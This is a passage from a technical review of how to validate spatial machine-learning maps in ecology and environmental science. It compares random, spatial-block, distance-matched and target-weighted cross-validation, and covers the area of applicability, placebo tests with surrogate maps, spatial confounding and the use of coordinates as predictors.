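Global maps have the same problem. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Ludwig and colleagues that re-examined two of them. For the abundance of nematode worms in soil, R² was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial ones. For specific leaf area (leaf area relative to dry weight), the figures were 0.62 and 0.30.

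Convolutional networks add a further complication because their input patches can cover some of the same ground. In the French plant study described earlier, each patch of the climate maps was 64 kilometres wide, so two plants ten kilometres apart, one due east of the other, would share about 84% of their climate patches. If a random split put one plant in the training set and the other in the test set, most of the test plant's climate input would also be in the training data.

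### The dispute over spatial blocks

Ploton and colleagues concluded that test points should be farther from the training data than the range of spatial autocorrelation, so that the two are independent. Modellers can do this by holding back whole blocks of territory for testing, or by excluding training data from a buffer around each test point.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, object that this measures the wrong thing. They define the error of a map as a fixed quantity:

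RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σ (ẑ(sᵢ) − z(sᵢ))² ]

where ẑ is the prediction, z is the truth, and the sum runs over all N cells of the map. Some of those cells are next to training points and some are far away. A test that scores only remote points leaves out the easy part of the map, and so exaggerates the error.

Their preferred test is a probability sample. Someone selects new cells at random, giving every cell a known, nonzero probability of selection, then measures the true values in those cells and calculates the error. If some cells are more likely to be selected than others, each squared error is weighted by the inverse of its cell's probability. Test cells may lie right beside training cells, because on average this happens as often in the sample as in the map. The estimate requires no assumptions about the model or autocorrelation, because the independence comes from the random selection.

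Wadoux and colleagues tested ways to estimate map error using a published biomass map of the Amazon, which they treated as the truth over an area of 928 by 1,642 kilometres. They drew 500 training cells in a regular, random or clustered pattern, trained a random forest on 28 predictors, and compared each estimate of its error with the actual error over the whole area. They repeated this 500 times for each pattern. Probability samples gave unbiased estimates. Cross-validation with random folds was nearly unbiased for regular and random training data, but underestimated the error for clustered data. Cross-validation with spatial blocks or buffers overestimated the error for all three patterns, and buffers did so severely.

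Wadoux and colleagues seem to be right about what a test of map accuracy should measure, but their advice is hard to follow for the people who need it most. Visiting several hundred random points in a rainforest is very expensive, and many ecological maps rely on databases that volunteers and earlier projects compiled for other purposes. Wadoux and colleagues accept that random folds are unreliable for clustered data, so someone with such data and no money for a new survey has no good option. They also saw no way to keep test points independent without making the test harder than the real task.

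Much of this conflict comes from the choice of distance. Wadoux and colleagues, following Ploton and colleagues, set their buffer at 350 kilometres because this was slightly more than the range of autocorrelation, which is how far apart two measurements must be before they are unrelated. But how hard a cell of the map is to predict depends much more on its distance from the nearest measurement. Ploton and colleagues had already made a map that accounts for this. For each cell, they found the distance to the nearest measured square and looked up the R² their buffered test had given at that distance.

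### Matching the distances that the map requires

If the aim is to estimate map accuracy, test points do not need to be independent of the training data. They need to be about as far from it as the cells of the map are. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, turned this idea into an algorithm called k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching, which chooses the folds by comparing two curves. G_map(r) is the share of map cells that have a measurement within distance r. G_cv(r) is the share of held-back measurements that have a training point within distance r. The mismatch between them is

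W = ∫ |G_cv(r) − G_map(r)| dr

For two lists of equal length, W is the average absolute difference between their values when both lists are sorted and paired in order. Suppose a map has four cells whose nearest measurements are 2, 10, 20 and 28 kilometres away. If random folds give test distances of 1, 2, 2 and 3 kilometres, W is 13. If large blocks give 30, 40, 50 and 60, W is 30. Folds that give 4, 9, 18 and 25 have a W of 2, so they make the best test of the three.

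The algorithm first checks whether the measurements are significantly closer to one another than the map cells are to the measurements. If not, it returns ordinary random folds. Otherwise it groups the measurements into geographic clusters, orders the clusters along the direction in which the data spread furthest, and assigns neighbouring clusters to different folds. Using fewer, larger clusters produces longer test distances. The algorithm tries up to 100 different numbers of clusters and keeps the folds with the smallest W. Because these folds can differ in size, the modeller should pool the predictions for all held-back measurements before calculating the error.

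Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues simulated an environmental variable over the Iberian Peninsula and sampled it using five patterns of 100 points each. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for all five, and W accounted for at least 60% of the variation in how far the estimates were from the truth. In a second simulation, of biomass across Europe, W accounted for only 28%, and distance matching was too optimistic when the data were strongly clustered. The team suggests that differences in the predictors, which distances on the ground do not capture, may also play a role.

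Random and regular data need at least ten folds. For strongly clustered data, two folds gave the smallest W, but four or six gave better estimates of the error, probably because a model trained on half the data is noticeably worse than the final one. The team recommends four or five folds for such data.

### The Amazon simulation repeated

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer then repeated the Amazon experiment and included distance matching, which Linnenbrink and Meyer had helped to develop. They trained random forests on the same kind of data, with 28 predictors and four sampling designs. The training points were random in the first design, missing from some areas in the second and clustered in the third. In the fourth, they all lay in one region and the model had to predict another. The team repeated each design 100 times and compared the true error with estimates from an independent random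 sample, random folds, spatial blocks and distance matching.

Random folds tended to underestimate the error unless the training points were randomly placed. Blocks greatly overestimated it when the points were random or nearly random, because the test distances were much longer than the map required. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for the first three designs.

When the model had to predict a new region, every form of cross-validation overestimated its accuracy, including those that used blocks or distance matching. No way of dividing the training data could reproduce conditions that the data did not contain. The team used a method described below to leave out the parts of the new region that differed too much from the training data, and the estimates became more accurate.

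These results explain most of the earlier disagreement by showing that blocks are too hard a test for one sampling pattern and random folds are too easy for another. The evidence so far comes from only one landscape and one kind of model, but the reasoning depends on where the test points are, so it should apply to deep networks too.

### Weighting the test to resemble the map

Measured places can differ from the rest of a map in ways other than distance. Half of the 503 stations that measure nitrogen dioxide in Germany are in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Even if the test distances perfectly matched those across the map, a test on these stations would mostly measure how well the model predicts nitrogen dioxide in cities.

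Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, propose to correct for this with target-weighted cross-validation. They describe each cell of the map by its predictor values and its distance from the nearest measurement, and divide each descriptor into a few classes, such as five levels of population density. They then generate test predictions by holding back one measurement at a time and removing the training points within a buffer around it. Varying the buffer's radius produces easy and hard predictions under many conditions.

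They then give every test prediction a weight. A procedure called raking adjusts the weights until the test predictions have the same share in each class as the map does. If 30% of the map is more than 20 kilometres from a station, test predictions at that distance must carry 30% of the total weight. The final estimate is

R = Σ wᵢLᵢ

where Lᵢ is the squared error of test prediction i and the weights wᵢ add up to one.

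A simplified version of the German example shows how much weighting can change the error estimate. In Brenning and Suesse's data, the errors of a linear model varied about three times as much in cities as in the countryside. Suppose the average squared error is 9 in the densest 2% of the country and 3 elsewhere. If half of the test points are in each group, the average is 6 and the RMSE is 2.45. Weighting the groups by their share of the map gives an average of 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 3 = 3.12 and an RMSE of 1.77, 28% lower. For the real data, the weighted estimates were typically 15–35% lower than the other estimates. Random folds can therefore also be too pessimistic if the measurements come mainly from places that are hard to predict.

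The true error over Germany is unknown, so the case study can't confirm that the lower estimates are more accurate. The supporting evidence comes from simulations in which Brenning and Suesse drew 200 points at random, in clusters, or mainly from one end of an environmental gradient. Only weighted tests that used the varying buffers (theirs and a related method that estimates the weights by regression) were nearly unbiased in all three cases. Distance matching removed the bias for clustered data but not for data drawn mainly from one end of the gradient.

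Weighting cannot make up for missing data. If no stations are in high mountains, weighting cannot show how well the model predicts there, and if very few are, the result depends on a handful of measurements. Brenning and Suesse report an effective sample size of 63 for the German network, so the weighted estimate was about as precise as one from 63 equally weighted observations. Raking also matches each descriptor separately, so it can get the shares of remote places and of mountains right and still give too little weight to remote mountains.

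### Which test suits which data

The best choice depends on how the measurements lie relative to the map.

| Training data | Suitable test | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern, with money for new measurements | Probability sample of the mapped area | Every cell needs a known chance of selection |
| Random or regular over the whole area | Random cross-validation with at least ten folds | Slightly pessimistic for regular data |
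| Clusters spread over the area | Nearest-neighbour distance matching | W should be small |
| Mostly from certain conditions, such as cities | Target-weighted cross-validation | Effective sample size, and whether the test covers all conditions on the map |
| From a different region than the map | Blocks or buffers as large as the gap | Probably still too optimistic |

Researchers often use cross-validation to choose predictors and settings as well. The best of many scores is partly due to luck, so the final estimate of accuracy should come from data that played no part in the choice.

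A poor split can also distort the comparison between a network and a simpler model. Ploton and colleagues found overfitting less obvious with linear models than with the random forest on the same data. A random split may therefore favour the more flexible model, which gains more from training points next to the test points.

### Where the estimate applies

A map's average error can hide large differences between places. If a model trained in lowlands is applied to a mountain range, its cross-validated error describes only the lowlands. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) introduced the area of applicability, the part of a map where predictor values resemble the training data closely enough for the cross-validated error to apply, on average.

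The method measures distance between predictor values, not distance on the ground. It first puts the predictors on a common scale by subtracting the mean of each one and dividing by its standard deviation. It then multiplies each predictor by its importance in the model, so that a difference in an influential predictor counts for more. For each cell k of the map, it finds the distance dₖ to the nearest training point and divides this by the average distance d̄ between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index:

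DIₖ = dₖ / d̄

Suppose a model uses temperature, with an importance of 2, and rainfall, with an importance of 1. A cell differs from its nearest training point by 0.27 standard deviations in temperature and 0.72 in rainfall. The weighted differences are 0.54 and 0.72, so the distance is √(0.54² + 0.72²) = 0.9. If the average distance between training points is 1.5, the index is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6.

The threshold comes from cross-validation. The method calculates the same index for every training point, using the nearest training point outside its fold. These values show how unfamiliar the test points were when the modeller measured the error. Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for checking spatial models, gives a later rule, which sets the threshold at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the difference between the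 75th and 25th percentiles. If the 25th and 75th percentiles are 0.10 and 0.22, the threshold is 0.22 + 1.5 × 0.12 = 0.40. The cell in the example has an index of 0.6, so it lies outside the area of applicability.

The threshold depends on the folds, so each error estimate applies to its own area. Meyer and Pebesma simulated a variable between 0 and 1 over Europe and sampled it at 500 points in 50 clusters. Random folds gave an estimated error of 0.021 and a small area, within which the true error was 0.024. Holding back whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.039 and a much larger area, within which the true error was 0.043. Both estimates were roughly right for their own areas, but the low error from random folds is misleading when applied to the whole map.

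In 972 simulations with random training points, the average difference between the cross-validated error and the true error inside the area of applicability was close to zero. In one of these simulations, the cross-validated error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

Many studies measure uncertainty by how much the predictions of a random forest's trees vary for each cell. In Meyer and Pebesma's example, the pattern of this variation did not match the pattern of true errors, whereas the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with those errors. Each tree's predictions are constant beyond the range of its training data, so the trees can give similar predictions for places unlike any they were trained on.

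These simulations were a favourable test, because the predictors fully determined the simulated variable. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between dissimilarity and error where the predictors explain less, as is usual with a poorly understood process. The prediction for a cell outside the area may be accurate, but the cross-validated error is not evidence that it is.

Several choices in the method are somewhat arbitrary. Taking the logarithm of a predictor leaves a random forest practically unchanged but alters the distances. A single unusual training point, even a mistaken one, can bring similar cells inside the area, so the software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also counts the training points near each cell in predictor space. It is also unclear which distances to use for deep networks, because two satellite images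 can differ in almost every pixel and still show the same kind of forest. One option is to measure distances between a network's internal features, and a later section covers using sparse features for this.

### Old-growth forest in the Carpathians

*Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of test can affect the case for deep learning. The researchers mapped old-growth forest, which has developed for centuries with little human disturbance, in Romania's Făgăraș Mountains. They mainly wanted to find out whether learned embeddings, a network's numerical summaries of each place, work better than ordinary satellite measurements. They used two ready-made sets of embeddings from large networks trained on satellite data: TESSERA, with 128 numbers for each ten-metre pixel,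 and AlphaEarth, with 64.

The team labelled 1,016 forest parcels as old-growth and 3,837 as not. It then trained several models, each of which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. All of them used data on terrain and distance to roads and paths. One used only these data, and the others also used TESSERA, AlphaEarth or conventional satellite measurements. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages a model's precision as it finds more of the old-growth parcels. A model with no skill would score 0.21, the share of old-growth among the labelled parcels.

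The first test was already stricter than a random split, because the team held back one of six large spatial blocks at a time. TESSERA scored 0.84, 0.08 better than both AlphaEarth and the conventional measurements, and this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But parcels on either side of a block's border can be close together, so the team repeated the test without the training parcels within ten kilometres of the test block.

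TESSERA's score then fell to 0.73. Its advantage over conventional measurements shrank to 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.11), and its advantage over AlphaEarth shrank to 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10). Both intervals include zero, but they also include advantages as large as the original one, so the embeddings may still be better. Some of the evidence for their superiority, however, came from parcels near the borders.

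A buffer also leaves less data for training, which could lower the scores by itself. To check this, the team removed the same number of parcels at random. Removing even half the training parcels this way lowered the scores by less than 0.04, so the smaller training set explains only part of the drop. Two results gave some support to the choice of ten kilometres. Scores stopped falling relative to random removal at buffers of eight to ten kilometres, and a model that used only coordinates lost all its skill at nine.

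With the buffer, adding any of the three sets of satellite data still improved the score by 0.21 to 0.25 over terrain and access alone. Convolutional networks with inputs of up to seven by seven pixels did no better than the tree-based models at the parcel level, perhaps because ten-metre pixels are too coarse to show the gaps and large crowns of an old forest.

The team used the buffered test to compare the predictors, but relied on the unbuffered one for its map of the Făgăraș Mountains. These choices are consistent because the unlabelled parcels there lie among the labelled ones, so the model can legitimately use nearby information. For a different mountain range, the buffered score would be more relevant. But both scores are probably too high for the forest as a whole, because the labels cover only clear cases. Parcels that were older than 80 years or had no recorded age were left unlabelled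 unless experts had confirmed them as virgin or nearly virgin forest, and many of these unlabelled parcels are likely to be harder to classify.

Ratsakatika and colleagues also calculated the area of applicability for the whole Carpathian range. With a threshold of 0.443, it included 98.4% of the forest in the study area and 65% of all Carpathian forest, but only 18.3% of the forest below 400 metres. These results show where new labels would help most. Falling within the area of applicability does not establish that the model is accurate there, and the team did not test it outside the Făgăraș Mountains.

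### What distance cannot detect

The dissimilarity index depends only on the predictors, so it does not change when the relationship between the predictors and the mapped quantity varies from place to place but the predictors stay the same.

Suppose someone trains a biomass model in one valley and applies it to the next, which has the same climate, soil and terrain. Loggers took the largest trees from the second valley 40 years ago. Its canopy has closed again, but the forest holds 200 tonnes of biomass per hectare instead of 300. Ploton and colleagues note that common satellite measurements usually stop responding above about 100 tonnes per hectare, so both valleys look the same from above. The index in the second valley is close to zero, and the model predicts 300 tonnes per hectare.

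If the training data had included both valleys, cross-validation would have shown larger errors, and someone might have gone looking for the cause. With data from the first valley alone, no choice of folds, weights or buffers could reveal the difference. (If logging also depended on one of the predictors, such as slope, it could distort the estimated effect of that predictor too, which is called spatial confounding.)

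Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer recommend considering geographic distance for this reason, even where the predictors resemble those in the training data. A remote place is more likely to differ in unmeasured ways. But the second valley might be only five kilometres away, in which case distance would give little warning, and nobody can list all the missing predictors of a poorly understood process in advance. The modeller would therefore have to measure some plots in the second valley, preferably at random locations.

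## Testing whether the predictors carry real information

In the logged valley example, a model made a bad prediction from familiar predictor values. A model can also predict well from inputs that have nothing to do with the quantity it maps. Its map may still be useful, but any ranking or explanation of its predictors would be misleading.

### Species ranges predicted from paintings

Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, made 20 predictors by projecting paintings onto a map of Europe and its surroundings. They modelled the ranges of 509 European species from these predictors, and again from 20 real predictors describing climate and topography. They scored the models by AUC and by the true skill statistic, which is the share of presences correctly predicted plus the share of absences correctly predicted, minus one. Its value is 0 for guessing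 and 1 for perfect prediction.

Most of the painting models counted as good on these scores, and some scored higher than the models with real variables. Yanco, McDevitt and colleagues (2020), in *A modern method of multiple working hypotheses to improve inference in ecology*, reproduce one such case, a land snail for which the painting models scored higher under a random split of the records. On average, the scores separated the two kinds of model better when the split tested whether a model could transfer to other areas.

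Fourcade and colleagues concluded that the usual evaluation statistics cannot show whether a model makes biological sense. They advise modellers to choose predictors based on knowledge of the species and to judge models only by how well they transfer to distant areas, interpreting even those scores with great caution. The previous section argued against using spatial blocks to estimate a map's error, because testing on distant areas may exaggerate it, but such a test may still be a good way to expose a meaningless predictor.

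Paintings work as predictors because they vary smoothly and several together identify a location. Suppose a snail lives only in the Alps, which happen to lie under a pale sleeve in one painting. A model can learn that pale places have snails, and use the other paintings to exclude the pale places elsewhere. This works even if the species' range has no environmental cause. Yanco and colleagues simulated animals that settled near one another regardless of habitat. Strong attraction produced tight clusters, and any map that happens to mark such a cluster will seem to explain it.

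### The information horizon

Behrens and Viscarra Rossel (2020), in *On the interpretability of predictors in spatial data science*, investigated how smooth a meaningless predictor has to be. They used soil measurements of zinc on the Meuse floodplain in the Netherlands (155 samples), silt in Rhine-Hesse in Germany (342) and clay in Piracicaba in Brazil (321). Instead of paintings, they used random fields, which are maps of noise generated with a chosen range of autocorrelation. They varied this range from a tenth of the soil property's own range to five times it, and trained a random forest on 100 independent fields at each setting.

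Cross-validated accuracy rose with the range of the fields and peaked when that range was similar to the range of the soil property. Fine-grained noise helped little. With ten fields instead of 100, the model needed longer ranges to predict well. Very smooth fields behave much like coordinates, so a few are enough to interpolate between samples.

From these results, Behrens and Viscarra Rossel define an information horizon, the range of autocorrelation above which nobody can interpret a predictor using knowledge of the process. It lies somewhere beyond the range of the mapped property. Range alone would exclude elevation, which often has a long range but also many local hills and valleys. They therefore also count a predictor's local peaks and troughs within the sampled area, and treat a long-range predictor as interpretable if it has more than ten. The horizon is not strict. In Piracicaba,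 coarse measures of which way the land faces lie beyond it, but they can be interpreted sensibly because they separate two kinds of bedrock.

The threshold of ten is a judgement. A more serious limitation is that the rule based on range would not have excluded the random fields that predicted best, because they had about the same range as the soil property. Behrens and Viscarra Rossel also require a predictor to have a relevant relationship to the soil, but that relationship is unknown when the process is poorly understood.

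### Running a placebo test

A placebo test compares a real predictor with fake ones that are equally smooth. The fake predictors are surrogate maps, which have the same autocorrelation as the real map but no link to the target. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose folds that suit the purpose of the map, and fit the model with and without the predictor. The reduction in cross-validated error is the predictor's gain.
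2. Generate 99 surrogates of the predictor without using the target.
3. Put each surrogate in the predictor's place, refit the model with the same folds and the same tuning effort, and record the gain.
4. Count the surrogates that gain at least as much as the real predictor. If there are m of them, p = (m + 1) / 100.

If three of the 99 surrogates do at least as well as the real predictor, p is (3 + 1)/100 = 0.04. The formula adds one because the real predictor is also one of the 100 maps in the ranking. If it had no link to the target, it would be equally likely to take any rank, so it would come fourth or better 4% of the time. With 99 surrogates, p cannot fall below 0.01. A modeller who tests 20 useless predictors should expect about one to reach 0.05. For a deep network, each gain should be averaged over several training runs, so with five folds and five runs per fold, 100 maps require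 2,500 fits.

Brain researchers often use such tests, because neighbouring parts of the cortex also tend to have similar values. *Bridging glucose metabolism and intrinsic functional organization of the human cortex* predicted how much glucose each part of the cortex uses from maps of how the cortex is organised, and compared the model with 1,000 surrogates of the target and 1,000 of the predictors. The real model beat 99.4% of the surrogate targets (p of about 0.007 by the formula above) and all of the surrogate predictors (p of about 0.001). Smoothness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the model's accuracy.

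When the model has other predictors, refitting it with surrogates could make the real predictor rank too low. Real elevation, for example, is usually correlated with temperature, so it adds little to a model that already includes temperature. A surrogate of elevation is unrelated to temperature and may add more, just by helping the model to recognise locations.

Wi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nonparametric Testing Approaches for Spatial Regression*, avoid the refitting. They model the target from the other predictors, by any method, and keep the residuals, the parts of the target this model leaves unexplained. They then measure the covariance between the residuals and the predictor of interest, shift the predictor's map by a random distance and direction, and measure it again. Repeating the shift many times gives the distribution of covariances expected by chance. For curved relationships,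 they use distance covariance instead. In their simulations, standard tests that should have raised false alarms 5% of the time raised them 10–20% of the time, and still raised them too often when the tests' assumptions were correct. The shift test's false alarm rate stayed at about 5%. With a deep network, the residuals should come from held-back data, because a network can fit its training data so closely that little remains to test.

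### How surrogate maps fail

The simplest surrogate is a random shuffle of the predictor's values among places. Shuffling destroys the spatial autocorrelation, so even an irrelevant predictor with spatial structure, such as a painting laid over the map, would easily predict better than the surrogate.

Shifting keeps the map intact, but part of it slides out of the study area. The traditional solution treats opposite edges as joined, so whatever leaves in the east returns in the west. Mrkvička, Dvořák and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the random shift approach for testing in spatial statistics*, explain that this test finds links too often because the join breaks the autocorrelation. The join might put a warm coast beside a cold mountain range, for example. They instead discard the parts that no longer overlap and adjust for the smaller sample. If a shift leaves 400 of 900 points, chance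 covariances are about √(900/400) = 1.5 times as large, so the test must scale them down before comparing them. This method also works for study areas that are not rectangular.

Either kind of shift requires at least one of the two maps to be stationary, as *Nonparametric testing of the covariate significance for spatial point patterns* (2022) points out. If biomass and temperature both rise steadily towards the equator, neither map is stationary. Many environmental maps have such trends.

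Other methods build a new map. *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD* describes one that shuffles the values, smooths them, and rescales the result to recover the original map's variogram. It then substitutes the original values to preserve their distribution. In *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) object that this approach assumes a stationary process. They cite earlier tests in which the false positive rate on very smooth maps was two to ten times the nominal rate, or 10–50% when it should have been 5%. Methods that rotate a whole map around a sphere had the same problem, and they also move missing regions onto places with data. On a global map of soils, rotation would put oceans over land.

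A third approach represents a map as a sum of wave-like patterns, from coarse to fine. A surrogate needs the same amount of variation at each wavelength as the original map. *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (2024) generates maps in which the variation at spatial frequency f is proportional to f^(−β), so a larger β makes a smoother map. The paper relates β to Moran's I, an index of autocorrelation that is near 0 for random values and near 1 for very smooth maps. This relation is useful for moderately smooth maps, but above a β of about 2.5 the index is too close to 1 to distinguish between degrees of smoothness.

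Koussis and colleagues make surrogate maps by splitting the original into waves and randomly rotating those of similar wavelength among themselves. They report the expected rate of false alarms over a wide range of smoothness. However, randomising the waves also removes sharp features. The surrogate of a river map looks more like clouds than rivers, and a convolutional network can distinguish it from the real map. The real map might rank above or below its surrogates because of its sharp features, whether or not rivers matter.

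The test itself is therefore worth checking. A modeller can lay the elevation of another region over the study area, treat it as the real predictor and run the whole procedure. Over many such maps, a valid test should give p of 0.05 or less about 5% of the time.

### Spatial confounding

A predictor can pass even a perfect placebo test and still have no effect on the target. Suppose loggers took the big trees from gentle slopes but not from steep ones. Steepness then carries real information about biomass, even if it doesn't affect tree growth. Spatial confounding occurs when an unmeasured, spatially patterned cause, such as logging, is correlated with a predictor and distorts the predictor's estimated effect.

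Let Y be biomass, X steepness and U freedom from logging, which nobody has mapped:

Y = bX + cU + ε

The noise ε is unrelated to X. A regression of Y on X alone estimates the slope as Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). Substituting the equation for Y gives Cov(X, Y) = b·Var(X) + c·Cov(X, U), so with enough data the estimated slope tends to

b + c · Cov(X, U) / Var(X)

The second term is the bias. If steepness has no effect (b = 0), c = 1, both variables have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6, then the estimated slope is 0.6.

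Held-out data from the same region will support this slope. If the noise has a variance of 0.2, steepness explains 0.36 of a total variance of 1.2, an R² of 0.30. New plots give the same result even if they come from a probability sample, because the loggers avoided steep ground there too. Adding more plots only makes the estimate of the wrong slope more precise. In a region where logging had nothing to do with steepness, the same model would have an R² of −0.30, worse than predicting the average everywhere.

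A deep network has the same problem, although its bias has no such simple formula. The network learns how biomass varies with its inputs, and those inputs stand in for logging wherever they are correlated with it.

### Remedies and what they assume

Many unmeasured causes vary smoothly over space, so one remedy is to fit a smooth surface over location to X and another to Y, subtract each surface from its variable, and regress the residuals of Y on those of X. If U has only broad spatial patterns, the surfaces absorb it and the slope tends to b.

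The remedy therefore assumes that U has no local variation correlated with X. If U does have such variation, the estimate can get worse. Suppose steepness has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 is broad and 0.2 is local, and its covariance with logging is 0.6, of which 0.44 is broad and 0.16 is local. Removing the broad part raises the bias from 0.6 to 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. This could easily happen if loggers choose their routes slope by slope. The remedy also needs X to have local variation, and temperature on a plain may have almost none once the trend is removed.

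Double machine learning extends the idea to flexible models and to many measured confounders. One model predicts Y from the confounders and location, and a second predicts X from the same inputs. Each makes its predictions on folds that it did not train on. Subtracting the predictions leaves residuals Ỹ and X̃, and the estimated effect is

b̂ = Σ X̃Ỹ / Σ X̃²

The method tolerates fairly inaccurate models because the resulting bias depends largely on the product of the two models' errors, so one model can be mediocre if the other is good. But the method assumes that the confounders and location together account for every common cause of X and Y. Location can stand in for an unmeasured cause only if that cause varies smoothly enough for the models to learn it. The method also fails if a model predicts steepness perfectly from location, because the estimate divides by the variation in X that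 the model leaves unexplained. Random folds are a risk here too if the plots are clustered.

The shift test of Wi and colleagues has the same structure, since it removes the effects of the other predictors before examining the one of interest. It corrects for the false confidence caused by autocorrelation, but not for confounding by an unmeasured variable. In the logging example, the residuals would still contain U, and the test would correctly find them related to steepness. Their recommended setting also leaves the correlations between the predictors intact while removing the other predictors' effects. This guards against false positives, but may also remove some of the tested predictor's real effect.

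Removing confounding is not always the right aim. Someone who needs a biomass map of the region and has no logging data should keep the slope of 0.6, because it makes the map more accurate as long as the correlation lasts. But a forester who wants to know whether trees grow better on steep ground needs an estimate of b.

### Coordinates as inputs

Modellers often include latitude and longitude as predictors, which lets the model learn a different average value for each part of the map. Coordinates can make up for a missing predictor, as the paintings did, without anyone mistaking them for a biological cause.

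In *Random forests with spatial proxies for environmental modelling*, Milà, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) tested when random forests predict better with spatial proxies, such as coordinates or maps of distance to fixed points. They simulated maps on a grid of 300 by 100 cells, drew 200 training points from one part of it, and compared forests with and without proxies. For predictions in a separate area, the forests without proxies always did better. Within the sampled area, proxies generally helped only if the points were random or regular and the other predictors left strong autocorrelation unexplained. With clustered points, proxies usually made no difference or made the predictions worse, but random cross-validation still ranked the forests with proxies higher. Cross-validation with nearest-neighbour distance matching ranked the models correctly.

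The forests also gave coordinates and distances more importance when the points were clustered, although these predictors helped least there. A high importance score may therefore only mean that the model uses location to recognise its training clusters. Milà and colleagues modelled fine-particle pollution in Spain from 124 clustered stations, using the density of main roads with and without location as predictors. Location appeared to improve the model substantially in cross-validation with random folds, but in distance-matched cross-validation R² was close to zero with or without it. For air temperature, measured at 195 well-spread stations, elevation and location together did almost as well as a full set of predictors.

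A predictor's importance at different distances can help identify such cases. Brenning's *Spatial machine-learning model diagnostics* describes spatial variable importance profiles, which measure how much a predictor contributes when the nearest training data are a set distance from the test point. A predictor that only labels locations should contribute less as this distance grows, but a confounded predictor may not if loggers behaved the same way across the region.

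Coordinates can also help show how much a model is missing. Li recommends treating latitude and longitude as a single input when dividing a prediction among its inputs, because neither means much without the other. Location's share then works like a separate starting level for each place. In a model of how US counties vote, Li interprets this share as the influence of context that is hard to measure, such as local history and culture. That is reasonable for voting, but the share would also include the effect of any ordinary variable the modeller forgot.

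Chen and Luo (2025), in *Reframing Spatial Dependence as Geographic Feature Attribution*, go further and propose that spatial dependence itself is the contribution of location to a prediction. They compared this contribution with local Moran's I, which measures how closely a place resembles its neighbours:

Iᵢ = (zᵢ − z̄) Σ wᵢⱼ(zⱼ − z̄) / S²

Here zᵢ is the value at place i, z̄ and S² are the mean and variance over the map, and the weights wᵢⱼ determine which places count as neighbours. If the weights add up to one, and a house price is 2 standard deviations above the mean while its neighbours average 1.5 above, I is 3. I is also positive for a cheap house among cheap ones, but negative for a cheap house among expensive ones.

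Chen and Luo trained tree-based models on coordinates alone, for five artificial patterns of 10,000 points each. They used SHAP, an attribution method covered in the next section, to calculate the contributions of latitude and longitude, then added the two. The size of this sum had a correlation above 0.94 with local Moran's I in every pattern. For seven variables in Californian housing data, the correlations were between 0.64 and 0.88.

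This agreement follows largely from the arithmetic. SHAP contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so when coordinates are the only inputs, their contributions sum to this deviation, d. If the model fits well and neighbours have similar values, local Moran's I is close to d²/S², which is correlated with the size of d. On a straight gradient, where all sizes of d up to the maximum are equally common, the correlation is √15/4, or 0.968. Chen and Luo report 0.9679 for their horizontal pattern.

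The result therefore shows that the model recovered the spatial structure of the data, which may be useful for checking a model. It is not evidence that location causes anything. Longitude itself does not make a house expensive, and the same calculation would work just as well if the pattern came from the coast, schools or a random number generator.

### Removing the landscape's structure

A convolutional network's predictors may carry information in how their values are arranged around a place. In the French plant study, Deneu and colleagues tested this by removing one kind of information at a time from the 64-by-64-cell patches and retraining the same architecture on what was left. For each species, they calculated the share of its test records for which the network ranked that species among the k most likely, then averaged these shares over all species.

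| Change to every patch | What remains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Highest |
| Random quarter-turns, the same for all layers | Arrangement, but not compass direction | Slightly lower for k up to about 40, then similar |
| Each layer rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Arrangement, but not actual values | Third |
| Cells shuffled within each layer | Values, but not arrangement | Among the three lowest |
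| Each layer replaced by its average | Average conditions nearby | Among the three lowest |
| Each layer filled with the value at the plant | Conditions at the plant itself | Among the three lowest |

The network did better when given only the shape of the landscape than when given only the environmental values. The shape showed where the ridges and valleys were, but not whether they were at 200 metres or 2,000. Deneu and colleagues conclude that spatial structure matters at least as much as the environmental values, and they connect this with theories about how fragmented habitat affects whether a population survives. Rotation reduced performance slightly, which suggests that direction matters for some species, for example if they grow on north-facing slopes.

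The paintings suggest a less interesting explanation. The pattern of ridges, coasts and soils in a patch many kilometres wide is nearly unique, so it can identify the place even after rescaling removes the actual values. Shuffling destroys most of this identifying pattern along with any ecologically meaningful structure. Because the team split the records at random, recognising a place would have helped the network to predict the plants recorded nearby. Repeating the comparison in test regions far from the training data would help to separate the two explanations, because recognition of training locations could not explain any advantage that the rescaled patches kept over the shuffled ones there.

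## Choosing an attribution method and testing it

Retraining a network without part of its input, as Deneu and colleagues did, shows which kinds of information help it across a whole dataset, but not which parts of one landscape raised or lowered the prediction for one place. Researchers use attribution maps for that, which assign each input location a share of a single prediction. Many methods produce these maps, and two methods can give the same input opposite signs without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

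### What each formula measures

Let f(x) be the network's prediction and xᵢ one of its inputs, such as the temperature in one cell. The simplest method is the gradient:

Sᵢ = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

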